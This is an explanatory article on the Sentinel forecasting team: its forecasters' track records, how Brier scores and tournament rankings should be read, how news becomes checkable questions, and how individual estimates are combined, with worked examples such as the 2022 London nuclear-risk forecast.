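# Sentinel's forecasting team: who the forecasters are, how they combine their judgments, and how accurate they have been

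## Who makes Sentinel's forecasts, and what record did they bring?

Sentinel is a small organisation that watches world news for early signs of global catastrophe and publishes weekly probabilities for how the most worrying stories might develop. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster from Madrid, and Rai Sur, a software engineer, founded it, and it received its first grant in March 2024. It has two teams. Sentinel says its foresight team follows current events, estimates the chance that they escalate into a large-scale catastrophe, and raises the alarm when that chance looks high enough. An emergency response team, a reserve of people with varied skills, would then try to limit the damage. The founders drew inspiration from VaccinateCA, a volunteer-led group, mostly from the technology industry, that phoned pharmacies during the COVID-19 pandemic and told Californians where to find vaccine more reliably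 than the state did. The public mostly sees Sentinel's weekly roundup, a newsletter that the foresight team writes after software has sifted millions of news items.

### The forecasters and how they joined

Sentinel's team page lists four forecasters: Sempere, who is head of foresight, Vidur Kapur, Tolga Bilge and "Lisa". The newsletter's by-line names Sempere, Bilge, Kapur and "belikewater". That by-line appears on the November 2025 issues in PodcastAI's *Sentinel Minutes*, an episode list for the audio version, and in Reletter's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, a directory entry from June 2026. Sempere still described himself as running Sentinel in October 2026, but the latest evidence of the others' involvement is the June by-line.

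Kapur studied medicine and public health and has worked in biosecurity research. Bilge has a master's degree in mathematics and does policy research at ControlAI, a non-profit that works on AI risks. Sempere was a researcher at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and then ran a consultancy, Shapley Maximizers, whose profits funded Sentinel at the start.

All of them came from Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Sempere had co-founded some years earlier. Sentinel's team page describes the foresight team as "Top forecasters from Samotsvety" and has no open call for forecasters or entry test. Any vetting had therefore happened before Sentinel existed, on public forecasting platforms and within Samotsvety.

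In March 2024, a $10,000 grant through Manifund, a charitable funding site, paid for a proof of concept. By July, a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had added $85,000. By August, Sentinel had four forecasters, all Samotsvety members, and said its response team had ten people. Sempere and Sur then asked donors for more money and offered three possible budgets. The smallest was $345,800 a year, including $50,000 for a foresight team of five. The middle budget had $110,000 for six forecasters, and the largest had $150,000 for seven. The smallest budget works out to between $10,000 and $12,500 per forecaster, which is part-time pay, depending on whether the five include Sempere, whose salary was listed separately. Two years later, the team page and the by-line each still had four names, so the team doesn't seem to have grown, at least not publicly.

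*Samotsvety Forecasting*, a short reference entry on the group, credits its start mainly to Misha Yagudin, Sempere and Eli Lifland, who entered a forecasting tournament as a team and met regularly to argue over the questions. The group then added people with records of their own. When it estimated the risk of a nuclear strike on London in March 2022, Samotsvety (2022) named five members among the eight forecasters and thanked three outsiders, including Gregory Lewis and belikewater. Both were on the member list by May 2023. Molly Hickman, another later member, had finished eighth and fourth in the individual rankings of the two seasons that the team won. The list has since grown to sixteen names, nearly all with platform scores or tournament placings beside them. It gives no admission rule, but members appear to have been invited because of their visible records, often after some work together.

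### What the scores measure

Sentinel gives Kapur, Bilge and Lisa the title "Superforecaster". The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran in the 2010s, and people use it loosely for anyone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. When capitalized, it is a trademark of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of that research. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) give the company's threshold as the top 2% of users on its public site, Good Judgment Open, with more than 100 predictions.

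One test of any forecaster is calibration. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines a forecaster as calibrated if, among all the questions on which they said roughly p, the share that turned out "Yes" is close to p. If someone gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy should happen. But a person can pass this test while knowing very little. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

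The Brier score also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of two events and only one happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for the event that happened and 0.7² = 0.49 for the one that did not. The average is 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

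Good Judgment Open uses a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. It scores every possible answer to a question and adds up the results. On a yes-or-no question this exactly doubles the score, because a 70% forecast that something will happen is also a 30% forecast that it will not, and both have the same squared error. Honner (2023), in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score*, calculates that a 70% forecast scores 0.18 on this scale if the event happens and 0.98 if it does not. The scores are summed because some questions have more than two answers. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the example of forecasting which of four COVID-19 vaccines will prove the most effective. Published scores also fit the 0-to-2 scale. The Good Judgment Open medians that Samotsvety reports for Sentinel's forecasters lie between 0.253 and 0.372. On the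 0-to-1 scale, the typical user would be doing worse than someone who answers 50% to everything, which scores 0.25. On the 0-to-2 scale that person scores 0.5, so the medians look plausible.

A raw Brier score also depends on how hard the questions were. Platforms deal with this by comparing forecasters who answered the same ones. The relative Brier score is a forecaster's own Brier score minus the crowd's, so a figure below zero is better than the crowd. CSET-Foretell, the platform on which Samotsvety made its name and which later became INFER, did the comparison day by day. By Sempere and Lawsen's account, it (or a close variant of it) worked like this:

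$$\text{season score} = \sum_{\text{questions}} \frac{1}{T} \sum_{\text{days with a forecast}} \left(B_{\text{own}} - B_{\text{crowd}}\right)$$

Here B is the Brier score on a given day and T is the number of days the question was open. Days on which a person had no forecast add nothing to the score. The outer sum matters most for interpreting the results, because it means the platform totals the scores over all questions instead of averaging them.

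### The tournament wins

CSET-Foretell began at a Georgetown University research centre. By August 2022, according to INFER's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs were running it to inform US government policymakers. It is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its 2020 season ran from February 2020 to the end of March 2021, and its 2021 season from then until December. The platform now ranks 152 people for the 2020 season and 397 for the 2021 season. Sempere reported in his Forecasting Newsletter (2021) that he finished fifth out of 646 in the 2020 season, so the 646 and the 152 were presumably counted by different criteria.

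Samotsvety won both seasons. The bottom row of the table covers the same 2021 season, using figures from an earlier version of the group's own page.

| Season | Samotsvety | Second-best team | Paid professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −0.912 | −0.062 | no figure |
| 2021 | −3.259 | −0.889 | −0.267 |
| 2021, earlier count | −2.43 | −1.039 | +0.064 |

The professionals are a tougher comparison than the crowd. In early 2021 the platform began paying "Pro Forecasters" to support its analysis for policymakers. It invited some of its existing users and opened the remaining places to anyone who could prove a top record on a similar site.

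The 2021 figures probably changed because INFER scored some questions after the season ended. Questions can stay open for years, and INFER updates its team rankings whenever it scores one. The lead over the second team widened from about 1.4 points to about 2.4.

Much of Samotsvety's fame rests on a ratio of such totals. In *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander quoted the claim that the team was "around twice as good as the next-best team" in relative Brier score. The Samotsvety page with the earlier count gives a ratio of 2.3, which fits that claim, but the later figures for the same season give 3.7. The ratio for 2020 is nearly 15, which is too large to be a plausible measure of how much more skilled the team was than its nearest rival.

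Ratios of these scores are misleading partly because zero means "as good as the crowd" rather than "no skill". If a rival barely beats the crowd, the ratio becomes enormous, and a ratio against the earlier figure for the professionals (+0.064) is meaningless because that figure is worse than the crowd's. Totals also depend on how many questions a team answers. A team that beats the crowd by 0.02 on each of 100 questions scores −2, while a team that beats it by 0.04 on each of 25 questions scores −1, so the first team's total looks twice as good even though it beat the crowd by half as much per question.

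Forecasters who know nothing about a question can still gain points by copying the crowd. Suppose two forecasters give 20% and 60%, and a newcomer copies their average, 40%. Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the first two score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, and the newcomer scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.04 and 0.36, an average of 0.20, and the newcomer scores 0.16. The newcomer beats the average by 0.04 in both cases. Sempere and Lawsen prove that this strategy works whenever the crowd's score is the average of its members' scores, and conclude that a forecaster who wants a good total should copy the crowd rather than leave a question blank.

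They also found a more serious flaw, in the time weighting. Imagine a question that stays open for a year about an event with a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance afterwards. A forecaster says p for two weeks and 0% from then on. If the event happens, the question closes early and those two weeks count as the whole of it. If it does not, they count as 2 weeks out of 52. The expected score is

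$$0.1\,(1-p)^2 + 0.9 \cdot \tfrac{2}{52} \cdot p^2,$$

which is lowest at p ≈ 74%. The honest answer was 10%.

Sempere published this in June 2021, a few months after winning one season on that platform and while he was competing in the next. He and Lawsen even cite his teammate as an example of a forecaster chasing points. Yagudin had commented on a question about antitrust suits against technology companies that could resolve "No" only years later: "If this question resolves positively I will get a lot of points." He added that he probably wouldn't care about his score by the time a "No" arrived. (A footnote says that the author on Yagudin's team did not share this outlook to the same extent.)

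It is hard to know how much of the margin came from this sort of thing, though rival teams faced the same rule and could have answered just as many questions. Winning twice by a wide margin, the second time against a field that included paid professionals, is good evidence that the three were better than nearly everyone else there, but it doesn't reliably show how much better. Samotsvety also says its members finished fifth, sixth and seventh individually in the 2020 season, so four people outside the team beat all of them.

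That team was Sempere, Yagudin and Lifland, and only Sempere is on Sentinel's list. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* quotes a Vox article reporting that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belonged to Samotsvety, and that the gap between them and fifth place was wider than the gap between fifth and tenth. Journalists often repeat this, but Sempere is the only one of the four who forecasts for Sentinel. Samotsvety's member entries rank Lifland first of all time, Sempere second and Yagudin third, and place Hickman in the top three at a slightly different date.

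### The forecasters' own scores

The other members of Sentinel's team should be judged on their own records. Samotsvety publishes Good Judgment Open scores for four of the people on Sentinel's team page or by-line, each with a median for comparison. To make the scores easier to picture, the last column of the table below gives the square root of the 0-to-1 Brier score, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* recommends. The superforecasters' 0.086, for example, becomes 0.29, which is what someone would get by always putting 71% on the correct answer. Each Good Judgment Open score is first halved to put it on the 0-to-1 scale, a conversion that is exact only for yes-or-no questions.

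| Forecaster | Brier score (0 to 2) | Median | Ratio | Steady confidence in the right answer, own against median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolga Bilge | 0.164 | 0.254 | 0.65 | 71% against 64% |
| Nuño Sempere | 0.206 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 68% against 62% |
| Vidur Kapur | 0.276 | 0.372 | 0.74 | 63% against 57% |
| belikewater | 0.208 | 0.253 | 0.82 | 68% against 64% |

All four beat the median by a clear margin, though the margin looks smaller in the last column than in the ratios, at three to seven percentage points of steady confidence. Across the twelve Samotsvety members with published ratios, the range is 0.63 to 0.82. Sentinel's four span almost all of that range, so they are not just the group's top scorers.

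The order of the table is weak evidence of who forecasts best. Kapur has the worst raw score, but the median beside it is also by far the worst, which suggests harder questions. Ranking by the gap from the median instead of the ratio puts Kapur first (0.096), just ahead of Bilge (0.090) and Sempere (0.084). Samotsvety's list does not give the number of questions behind each score, which would show how much luck could have affected it.

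Samotsvety compiled these numbers about its own members, and all four entries date from May 2023, before Sentinel existed. Anyone can sign up to Good Judgment Open, so its median user is much easier to beat than another Superforecaster. Some outside evidence supports Samotsvety's numbers. Kapur finished fourth in a COVID-19 forecasting tournament, on both initial and final forecasts, and Bilge and belikewater have both been professional forecasters for INFER. Samotsvety marks Bilge, Kapur and belikewater as Superforecasters but not Sempere, so the evidence for his skill comes mostly from the INFER results.

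A bigger reservation is that Brier scores barely measure skill at forecasting unlikely disasters, which Sentinel exists to watch for. If the true chance of something is 1% and a forecaster says 3%, the error worsens their score by an average of 0.0004 on the 0-to-1 scale. Saying 40% when the true chance is 60% worsens it by 0.04, a hundred times as much. An average over a few hundred platform questions therefore almost entirely measures how well people forecast events that are neither very likely nor very unlikely, and someone could have an excellent score despite giving every remote catastrophe three times its true chance.

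### Praise, and a correction from inside

Alexander wrote in March 2022 that Samotsvety had "some of the best superforecasters in the world", and that science had settled the question of whom to trust. He was using "superforecasters" loosely. In a note on nuclear risk four days earlier, Samotsvety had identified only one of the five members who took part, Juan Cambeiro, as holding Good Judgment's superforecaster title, and Cambeiro was not on the team that won the tournament. Sempere and Sur later quoted Alexander's passage when they asked donors to fund Sentinel, but he had been praising the tournament team, and two of its three members were not among the people the donors would be paying.

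In November 2024, a supporter named Saul reposted that appeal on a public forum and went further, calling Samotsvety "far and away, the best forecasting team in the world". A commenter who referred to the team as "we" replied that this "seems overstated" and described the Swift Centre, Good Judgment and Metaculus's professional forecasters as "pretty good as well". The commenter thought the team's advantage over them was its focus.

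The evidence supports the reply better than the praise. Samotsvety did not compete against those other groups as teams in either INFER season, so the results can't be used to rank them. The groups also share people. Bilge forecasts for the Swift Centre, and Bilge, Kapur and belikewater all hold Good Judgment's title.

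## How does a week's news become a set of forecasts?

Sentinel publishes its roundup on Mondays. It has described the early steps of producing it, in which software collects and sorts the news, and has released some of the code. It has said much less about how people choose questions and make numerical forecasts, so the best evidence for that part is the published roundups.

### Collecting and sorting the news

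Sempere recalls in *History and origins of the Sentinel project* that the first version of his software searched the news continuously for certain keywords, passed the results to a language model, and emailed the forecasters if the model rated something urgent enough. He describes it as "relatively ad-hoc, underbaked and overwhelming". Sentinel told donors that its tools were analysing about 2 million items a week by August 2024, and has since given the figure only as "millions".

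A later tool, *Eye of Sauron*, collects items from sources that include Google News, Wikipedia's current events page, Chinese military news and GDELT, a database of news coverage from around the world, according to Sentinel's documentation. Language models filter the items, and the software groups related ones into clusters. A person then reads summaries of what is left, filters out duplicates by keyword and marks items or whole clusters as processed. A separate tool gathers posts from Twitter accounts and uses OpenAI's models to summarise them by topic. Sentinel warns that this second tool "may not work as well if it is widely known".

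Sentinel doesn't seem to have published how many items pass the filter, or any test of what it wrongly discards. If the team looked at 2,000 items in a week, the software would have dropped 999 out of every 1,000 before anyone saw them. Mistakes at this stage could matter more than a poor probability later, because the forecasters can't ask a question about an event they never heard of. They presumably also follow the news themselves, so they would catch the big stories but might miss the obscure early signs that Sentinel wants to find.

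All the documented uses of AI models are for sorting and summarising. Sentinel says that models do "an initial prioritization pass" and that the foresight team supplies the probabilities. Sur and Sempere (2025), writing in *Sentinel* in November, still described a combination of software and human judgment, and Sentinel attributes the numbers in its issues up to 1 June 2026 to "our forecasters". Nothing public suggests that a model produces any of the estimates. It is not publicly known whether individual forecasters consult a model first, and it's unclear whether anything changed over the summer and autumn of 2026.

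Once the news is sorted, one forecaster leads the work each week, at least under the arrangement Sempere set up in 2024 after running the team himself for a few weeks. Sentinel has not said who proposes the questions, how many the team rejects, or whether everyone has to answer all of them.

### Turning a war into questions

The roundup of 9 March 2026 is an example of this stage's output. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran nine days earlier. Iran was firing missiles and drones at countries in the region, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, had fallen by more than 90%. Signals conflicted on whether US ground troops would seize nuclear material, the oil terminals on Kharg Island or the oilfields of Khuzestan.

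Sentinel turned these worries into the questions below. The aggregate is the geometric mean of the forecasters' individual estimates, and the range runs from the lowest estimate to the highest.

| Question | Aggregate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 US troops in Iran before May | 21% | 7% to 38% |
| More than 100 US and Israeli deaths, combined, before July | 38% | 15% to 60% |
| No airspace closures outside Iran related to the war during April | 39% | 30% to 55% |
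| Weekly Hormuz shipping back to at least 75% of pre-war levels before April | 39% | 20% to 58% |
| The same, before May | 61% | 50% to 75% |
| Highest Brent crude oil price before April | $135 | $110 to $150 |
| The same, before May | $143 | $112 to $175 |

Each question has a deadline and something to count, so people who disagree about the war can still agree on the answer afterwards. The forecasters didn't turn everything they discussed into a question. For example, they debated whether Iran could exhaust its opponents' supply of interceptors and identified the number of missiles and drones launched each day as a key indicator, but they published no forecast of that number.

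"Will the war end soon?" would have been much harder to settle, because "soon" has no date and it is often unclear whether a war has ended. By 16 March, Donald Trump had called the war "very complete", said that the US hadn't "won enough", and promised to end it when "I feel it in my bones". By 13 April there was officially a ceasefire, but the US Navy was blockading Iranian ports. Forecasters could reasonably have disagreed about whether the war was over, and nobody could have scored their answers. Sentinel therefore asked a question that could be checked, about airspace closures in April, "as an operationalization of whether the conflict will end soon".

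The stand-in can give the wrong answer in both directions. If a stray drone closed a Gulf country's airspace for an hour on 2 April and the two sides signed a peace treaty the next day, the answer would be "no" even though the war had ended. If the US bombed Iran all month while the neighbours kept their airspace open, the answer would be "yes". The 39% is therefore not the probability that the war would end soon, and may well be lower than that probability, since a single closure anywhere outside Iran is enough for a "no". The roundup also doesn't define how long or extensive a closure must be to count.

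Sentinel used other proxies in other weeks. On 2 March it gave a 48% chance of more than 50 US deaths by the end of the year and a 58% chance of more than 100 Israeli deaths, and described this as partly a proxy for how long the war would last. But death tolls also depend on how intense the fighting is and how well air defences work. On 16 March it estimated when the US would cease major military operations against Iran, counting only a halt of at least a week. The aggregate forecast was 19 April, with a range from 28 March to 10 May. This is closer to the original worry, although an eight-day pause would count as an end. On 20 April it gave a 20% chance (5% to 40%) of "ongoing hostilities" on 3 November, without defining hostilities. Because the question kept changing, readers can't follow a single probability of peace through the spring.

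Sentinel sometimes repeats a question, which makes changes in its forecasts easier to see. In March 2025, it estimated an 18% chance of a UN-recognised famine in any part of Gaza by the end of the year. In August, it raised that estimate to 41%. It also reported in August that a ceasefire it had given a 44% chance a month earlier had not happened, and it estimated a 17% chance of one in the following 30 days.

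Small differences in wording can change which events a forecast covers. The summary of the 13 April issue gives a 50% chance that Iran's Revolutionary Guards will "attack" a US Navy vessel before June, while the main text gives the same 50% to Iran attacking and damaging one. A missile that missed would count only under the first wording. The numbers can also differ between versions of an issue. The web text of that issue gives a 48% chance that Israel would conduct fewer than 30 airstrikes on Hezbollah north of Lebanon's Litani River in June, but the summary of the audio version on Apple Podcasts gives 65%, presumably because Sentinel changed the figure after one version was published.

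A checkable question can also miss what matters, for example by setting too late a deadline. On 2 March, Sentinel gave a 72% chance that the US government would reverse its designation of the AI company Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by the end of 2027. A reader objected that the uncertainty would do damage long before then and suggested a horizon of about two months. Sentinel agreed that the company would have to win fast enough for it to matter.

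Some events offer nothing convenient to count, so the forecasters judge the outcome themselves. In autumn 2025, Sentinel's *CIA authorized to operate in Venezuela* gave a 14% chance that, if a planned summit between Trump and Vladimir Putin took place, the forecasters would "collectively judge" that Moscow and Kyiv had agreed to make significant concessions before 2026. This keeps the question close to what people care about, but it leaves the forecasters to decide whether their own forecast was right. Another autumn issue, *Gaza ceasefire agreed*, gave a 3% probability that Russia had caused either a recent fire at a US energy facility or a recent explosion at a defence facility. That forecast is about the past, and there may never be a clear answer to score it against.

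### Questions with an "if" in them

The Trump-Putin question is a conditional forecast, a probability that applies only if something else happens first. If the condition fails, the forecast can't be scored. The issue of 20 April 2026 has a chain of conditional forecasts about the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement under which US states would give their Electoral College votes to whoever wins the most votes nationwide. The compact takes effect once its members hold 270 electoral votes. Virginia had just joined, bringing its total to 222.

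The forecasters gave a 12.5% chance (10% to 20%) that the compact would reach 270 electoral votes by 7 November 2028. They gave a 35% chance (10% to 57%) that the Supreme Court would approve the compact if it reached 270 by then and the court ruled on it. They then put the probability of a US civil war by 2030 at 2% (0.5% to 7%) if the compact reached 270 and stood, and at 1.6% (0.45% to 3.5%) if it did not reach 270.

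The team's published probability of civil war is slightly higher with the compact than without it, but the difference may reflect one forecaster's opinion rather than the group's. According to the text, one forecaster sees a "big jump", from 2.5% to 7%. If four people answered, that jump alone would raise the geometric mean by about 29%, and the two published figures differ by only 25%, so the other forecasters' estimates may hardly have changed.

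The two questions also leave out an important case, in which the compact reaches 270 and the Supreme Court then strikes it down. By the team's own numbers, a ruling would have a 65% chance of going this way, and this could plausibly be the most inflammatory outcome.

Conditions can also delay the scoring of a forecast. On 2 March, Sentinel gave a 34% chance that Anthropic would raise money at a higher valuation by the end of 2026, if the government had not reversed its designation of the company by the end of 2027. Sentinel will know by the end of 2026 whether Anthropic raised the money, but it can't score the forecast until the end of 2027, because the government could still reverse the designation before then.

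### How the forecasters argue

The roundups usually summarize disagreement as a range and a sentence or two. Sentinel's podcast *Iranian Regime Change?*, recorded shortly after the Israeli and US strikes on Iran in June 2025, lets listeners hear the forecasters argue at length. Sur asked Sempere, Kapur and Lisa how likely the regime was to fall by the end of August and by the end of the year, and asked again after about half an hour of discussion.

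| Forecaster | By end of August, before and after | By end of 2025, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere | 7%, then 5% | 25%, then 20% |
| Kapur | 10%, then 11% | 15%, then 17% |
| Lisa | 50–60%, then 45% | 60–70%, then 65% |

Sempere and Kapur both started from a base rate, or how often such events happen. Sempere counted the regimes that had fallen around Iran in 25 years, including those in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and got 2% to 4% a year. He thought the strikes had raised the risk, but not from 1 in 50 to 1 in 2. Kapur used Iran's history, which included a foreign-backed coup in 1953 and a revolution in 1979. Kapur put the chance of regime change over the next six months at 2% if forced from outside and 12% to 13% if from within, arguing that the regime could replace its dead commanders, that there were no mass protests, and that neither Trump nor Benjamin Netanyahu seemed fully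 committed to overthrowing the regime.

Lisa gave more weight to recent events. Israel had killed many of the regime's leaders and hit the headquarters of its repressive forces, and the 86-year-old Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had barely appeared in public and might be dying. Lisa also pointed to inflation of nearly 40%, power cuts, corruption and the closure of two-thirds of the country's mosques. Even without the strikes, Lisa would have expected the regime to last only another one to five years.

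The main disagreement was about timing. Sempere accepted much of this analysis but said it would be equally valid if the regime fell three years later. Lisa answered that the chaos after the strikes and Khamenei's possible death made the coming months the most dangerous. Kapur replied that a country's problems don't by themselves bring down its government, and doubted the rumours about Khamenei's health. Sur asked why the regime's survival so far wasn't evidence of its strength, and Lisa said the damage might topple the regime only if it also lost its leader.

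This changed the forecasts very little. Sempere said he would "go up a little bit" but then gave lower figures than before, so he had probably forgotten his first ones (or the AI-generated transcript is wrong). Lisa came down by about five points after Sempere argued that so much volatility should push a forecast towards 50%. That argument gave Sempere and Kapur more reason to raise their August estimates than it gave Lisa to go below 50%. Lisa also gave a more general reason, that being far from a group of good forecasters is "a red flag", though staying there can be reasonable with strong justification. The regime was still in power at the end of the year, which favours the two lower forecasts, although one outcome can't show who reasoned better.

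### What readers cannot see

Sentinel has not said whether its forecasters make their weekly estimates before or after the discussion. People who have heard each other's numbers tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so a narrow range of estimates is then weaker evidence that they are right. On the podcast, the forecasters gave estimates both before and after their discussion, but even the first round wasn't independent. When Sempere gave his opening 25%, he said he was confused because Kapur and Lisa were "at different extremes", so he already knew roughly what they thought.

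The number of people behind each forecast isn't public either. In March 2026 a reader asked whether the estimates came from just the four authors or from more people each week, and no answer appears under the question. The by-line isn't a reliable guide, because Apple Podcasts lists only Sempere as the author of the issues of 20 April and 4 May, yet both give ranges, which require at least two people. At least three people must have answered the civil war question, because the text and the range together show separate estimates of 0.45%, 2.5% and 3.5% for the case in which the compact falls short. The issue of 9 March also quotes a forecaster "in our broader network", but it is unclear from the issue whether people in that network contribute to the aggregates or only to the discussion.

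Each title also starts with a coloured symbol. In August 2025, Sentinel explained that green meant it saw no signs of global catastrophic risks arriving in the short term. The symbol was yellow on 2 March 2026, after the attack on Iran. When readers asked what this meant, Sentinel confirmed that the war was the reason but admitted that the codes were "a bit undefined". The symbol was still yellow on 11 May and green again on 18 May, in the same issue that reported that the World Health Organization had declared an international health emergency over Ebola. Two weeks later it remained green, while the forecasters gave a 55% chance of more than 20,000 Ebola cases by the end of the year. The green symbol and the forecast could be consistent, since an outbreak can be terrible without threatening a global catastrophe, but Sentinel has not published a probability at which the colour changes.

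Readers also can't tell from the colour whether Sentinel has called on its emergency response team. Sentinel says that the foresight team alerts the responders first and the public afterwards. Sempere writes that in the project's early months, Sentinel partially convened the response team around Iranian strikes on Israel. It had warning of the strikes both a week and a day ahead, he writes, but the team took no action.

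## How are several forecasts combined into one probability?

Sentinel told a reader in March 2026 that its aggregate is "the geometric mean" of its forecasters' estimates. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. Sentinel didn't say whether it multiplies the probabilities or the odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't).

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. The geometric mean of these probabilities is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 30%. Their probabilities that the event won't happen are 90% and 10%, so the geometric mean is again 30%, and the two results add up to 60% instead of 100%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1/9 and 9, is √(1/9 × 9), or 1, which means a 50% chance that the event happens and a 50% chance that it doesn't.

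### Which mean does Sentinel use?

The roundups generally print only aggregates and ranges, not the individual estimates that would settle whether Sentinel takes the geometric mean of probabilities or of odds. One forecast, from 20 April 2026, is limited evidence. Sentinel gave the Democrats a 41% chance of taking the US Senate, with a range from 10% to 63%. If four people answered, the geometric mean of their probabilities could have been at most 40%, even if three of them said 63%, while the geometric mean of their odds could have been as high as 46%. With five or more people, either method could produce 41%.

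Samotsvety's older forecasts are better evidence. In October 2024, Samotsvety published its forecasters' estimates of how likely various catastrophes were to kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. These are some of the aggregates.

| Catastrophe | Aggregate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
| Something not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% |
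| World war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |
| US civil war | 0.92% | 0.05% to 3% |

The categories overlap, so the figures can't be added up. An AI-designed biological weapon used in a world war would count under AI, biological weapons and world war.

For AI, the page lists six estimates: 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The geometric mean of odds for n forecasters with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is

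$$O = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{O}{1+O}.$$

The six odds are 0.111, 0.0101, 0.667, 0.190, 0.0204 and 0.538. Their product is about 0.00000157, and the sixth root of that is 0.108. Dividing 0.108 by 1.108 converts the odds to a probability of 9.7%. Other methods give quite different answers from the same estimates.

| Method | Chance of an AI catastrophe |
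|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 8.7% |
| Median | 13% |
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% |

Samotsvety took the geometric mean of its forecasters' odds, as its introduction says. The label beside the estimates reads "Geometric mean of forecaster probabilities", but the 9.7% in the detailed entry for AI shows that Samotsvety used odds. Sentinel's forecasters came from Samotsvety, so Sentinel's "geometric mean" is probably also of odds.

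The page's summary and detailed entries don't always match. The summary gives 23% for war and 12% for world war, while the detailed entries give 25% and 15%. The summary's ranges start at 18% and 5%, but neither figure is among the estimates listed in the entries. Adding them to the lists lowers the aggregates to exactly 23% and 12%, so the summary probably includes someone's estimates that the entries omit.

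### The London forecast

The choice of method mattered much more in March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. People were asking whether to leave major cities, and Samotsvety gathered eight forecasters to estimate the risk of dying in a nuclear explosion in London within a month. It broke the question into four steps, which J. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear-policy specialist, later estimated in a critique edited by Josh Rosenberg, who was working with Tetlock's research team.

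| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia have a nuclear exchange within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a nuclear weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, an informed person has failed to leave in time | 25% | 70% |
| Share of people in London who die | 78% | 78% |
| Risk of death within a month | 24 in a million | 370 in a million |

Samotsvety multiplied the probabilities of the steps (0.00067 × 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.78) to get a total of about 24 in a million. For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an expected loss of about ten hours. Samotsvety didn't recommend leaving.

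The estimate of 24 in a million also depended on trimming, which means dropping the highest and lowest estimates before aggregating. Without trimming, the result was 3.1 in a million, nearly eight times lower. The individual estimates ranged from 0.0001 to 112.5 in a million, and the lowest, one in ten billion, caused most of the drop. A geometric mean responds to ratios, so each time one of eight forecasters divides their estimate by ten, the aggregate falls by a quarter. If the lowest forecaster had said one in a million instead, the untrimmed aggregate would have been about 10 in a million. An estimate of exactly zero would have made the aggregate zero, regardless of the other seven. An arithmetic mean would have been at least 14 in a million because of the highest estimate alone.

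Samotsvety seems to have trimmed each step separately. Removing 0.0001 and 112.5 from eight answers with a geometric mean of 3.1 leaves six with a geometric mean of about 9.5, rather than 24. Sempere's own 5% estimate for London being hit was the lowest in the group, so it did not count towards the 18%.

Here, dropping the highest and lowest forecasts raised the combined probability a lot, because the lowest was much further from the rest in ratio terms. Samotsvety justified the trimming by "the extremity of outliers", so it apparently decided to trim after seeing the forecasts. It published the untrimmed figure in a footnote, and both figures supported staying in London.

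Scoblic and Rosenberg objected most strongly to the 18%. It implies an 82% chance that London would be spared even after NATO and Russia had begun using nuclear weapons on each other, although strategists have argued since the early Cold War about whether anyone could control such an escalation. Russian doctrine calls for strikes on administrative and political centres, and London is both. Scoblic and Rosenberg also questioned Samotsvety's claim that new ways of calming a crisis had made the world safer since the Cold War. Samotsvety linked to the hotline between Washington and Moscow as an example, but it dates from 1963, and most of the arms control treaties between the two countries had since collapsed.

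Yagudin and Sempere replied that their readers would probably leave early, which accounted for a threefold difference. They wrote that adjusting for this put Scoblic's estimate within their group's range. By the published figures, the adjusted estimate would be about 130 in a million, slightly above the group's highest forecast.

Their other correction concerned a published estimate Scoblic had discussed, which put the chance of a US-Russian nuclear war at 0.38% a year. That figure was the arithmetic mean of several sources, and the geometric mean of odds would have been 0.13%. Scoblic accepted the point and said it would lower his probability "a bit", but his own estimate of 370 in a million didn't use the published figure. It came from a 5% chance of a conventional war within a year and a 25% chance that such a war would turn nuclear.

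Yagudin and Sempere thought these two corrections accounted for the gap. But the forecasts differed most on whether London would be hit (65% against 18%, a factor of 3.6), and neither correction affects that step. Yagudin and Sempere also argued that there were about four possible outcomes (an accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, or wider escalation), so even someone who knew nothing should say 25% rather than 50%. Scoblic answered, correctly, that anyone could lower the figure further by listing more kinds of containment. The two sides disagreed about nuclear strategy, and changing how forecasts are averaged can't resolve that.

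### The case for each method

One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it is more sensitive to very low estimates than the arithmetic mean. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays at about 5% if the insider's estimate drops to 0.01%, so the insider's knowledge barely affects it. The same change lowers the geometric mean of odds from 1.04% to 0.33%.

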